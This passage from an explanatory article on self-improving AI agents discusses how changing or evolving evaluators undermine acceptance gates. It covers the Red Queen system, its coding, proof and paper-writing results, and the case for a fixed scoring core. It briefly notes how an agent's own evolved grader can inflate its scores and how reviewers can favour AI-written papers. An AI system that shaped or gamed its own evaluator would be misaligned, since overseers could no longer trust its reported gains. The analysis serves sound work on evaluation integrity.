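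A paired comparison on 10,000 fresh problems has a margin of 2.4 points, regardless of the prompt's length. But unlike the two gates, this test needs new problems for every candidate.

### When the scorer changes

All these guarantees assume that the scoring method stays the same. Suppose the maths agent's old scorer checks only the final answer, while a new one also requires correct working. The table shows the true success rates of three versions under both scorers.

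| Version | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% |
| After the first edit | 65% | 44% |
| After the second edit | 61% | 48% |

The gate accepts the first edit for a gain of 5 points under the old scorer. The team then changes the scorer, and the gate accepts the second edit for a gain of 4 points under the new one. Both decisions are correct, but the final agent is only 1 point better than the original under the old scorer and 2 points worse under the new one. The gains don't add up to 9 points because they were measured with different scorers.

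A certificate under the old scorer also can't justify adopting a new one. Higher scores from the new scorer can't justify it either, because a scorer that gave every answer full marks would produce the highest scores. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to the evaluation, along with consistent accounting for the total risk of error.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. This works in principle because the old function can be used to evaluate the consequences of the switch over the machine's whole life. A benchmark score rates answers to tasks, so it can't be used to evaluate a new scorer in this way. A team could instead run several searches with each scorer and compare the resulting agents on an independent measure, but that would test a search procedure.

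The team can separate changes in the agent from changes in the scorer by keeping frozen copies of the agent's versions and scoring each one with both scorers, as in the table. If it has saved the versions' answers, it only needs to rescore them. The tasks must not have influenced the versions or the new scorer, and each formal comparison needs its own share of the error budget.

This retest shows where the scorers disagree, but not which is right. If the agent's own system produced both, they may agree because they make the same mistake. Some reference, such as human judgments, executable tests or physical measurements, has to remain independent of the system.

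### Evaluators that evolve with the agent

Iacob and colleagues argue for letting the evaluator change. A fixed benchmark may be slow or easy to exploit, and a strong agent may reach its maximum score. For some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, there may be no direct benchmark. Their system is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

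The system divides its search into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents while the search develops rival evaluators. The system tests these rivals on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people have accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, the rival with the highest cautious estimate of its accuracy replaces the current evaluator if it scores higher.

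After replacing the evaluator, the system erases every result that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents' outputs and rescores them when the search needs them again. In a control run without erasure, the ranking of agents barely changed, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

If each estimate of accuracy on the anchor is within $\eta$ of the exact value and the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, the new evaluator can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the old one. With an $\eta$ of 2 points, a replacement could lower accuracy by up to 4 points. The system also uses the same validation examples to choose every replacement, so it can pick evaluators that fit those examples by luck.

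The results are most convincing for programming, where hidden tests can check the final agent. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the search used an evolving code reviewer alongside executable tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, while an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0 per cent.

For mathematical proofs, the ranking depends on the grader. Iacob and colleagues used a panel of three automated graders, including one that their own system had evolved. The table gives average scores out of 7.

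| Source of the proofs | All three graders | Without the system's own grader |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Search with a fixed evaluator | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| Search with an evolving evaluator | 4.33 | 4.03 |

The evolved prover's lead over the human-designed pipeline disappears without the system's own grader. Even the lead with all three graders is weak evidence that the evolved prover is better, because the standard errors are about 0.4.

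The paper-writing results don't depend on the system's own reviewer in this way. At a similar search cost, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the papers from the evolving search and 21.8 per cent from the fixed one, or 42.0 and 25.7 per cent excluding the system's own reviewer. However, no human reviewers saw the papers.

The automated reviewers may also have been unreliable. One from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this bias, the evolving system collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and it rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The selected reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of both AI-written and human-written papers and agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions in the anchor data. But people hadn't judged the AI-written papers, so equal acceptance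 rates don't prove that the reviewer was fair. If those papers were worse, a fair reviewer would have accepted fewer of them.

### What has to stay fixed

An acceptance gate can't support its guarantee if the system may change the standard the gate applies. This is the argument for a fixed core, such as the protected layer of Wu and colleagues. The Red Queen system partly keeps this principle. Its agents can't edit the software that controls scoring, and human labels or executable tests still serve as anchors. Its learned evaluators can change, but they mainly guide the search.

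The two approaches can work together when an independent test of the final product exists. A coding agent can develop its code with an evolving reviewer, and a gate can then use fresh executable tests to confirm the frozen result. The reviewer is then part of the proposer, so its mistakes can waste effort but can't invalidate the test.

A paper writer has no such test, because the anchor checks the reviewer on existing papers rather than on the writer's own. A reviewer that disagrees with people on 20 per cent of the papers from each of two writers could misstate the difference between their acceptance rates by up to 40 points. The evolved reviewer accepted 29 per cent of papers from the new writer and 10 per cent from the writer produced by the fixed search. The reviewer's errors could account for this entire 19-point difference, even if its 80 per cent accuracy carried over to AI-written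 papers.

People could measure the frozen reviewer's error rate directly by judging a fresh random sample of each writer's papers. The single-candidate bound requires about 600 papers per writer for a 5-point margin, and the team would have to judge a new sample whenever the writer or the reviewer changed.
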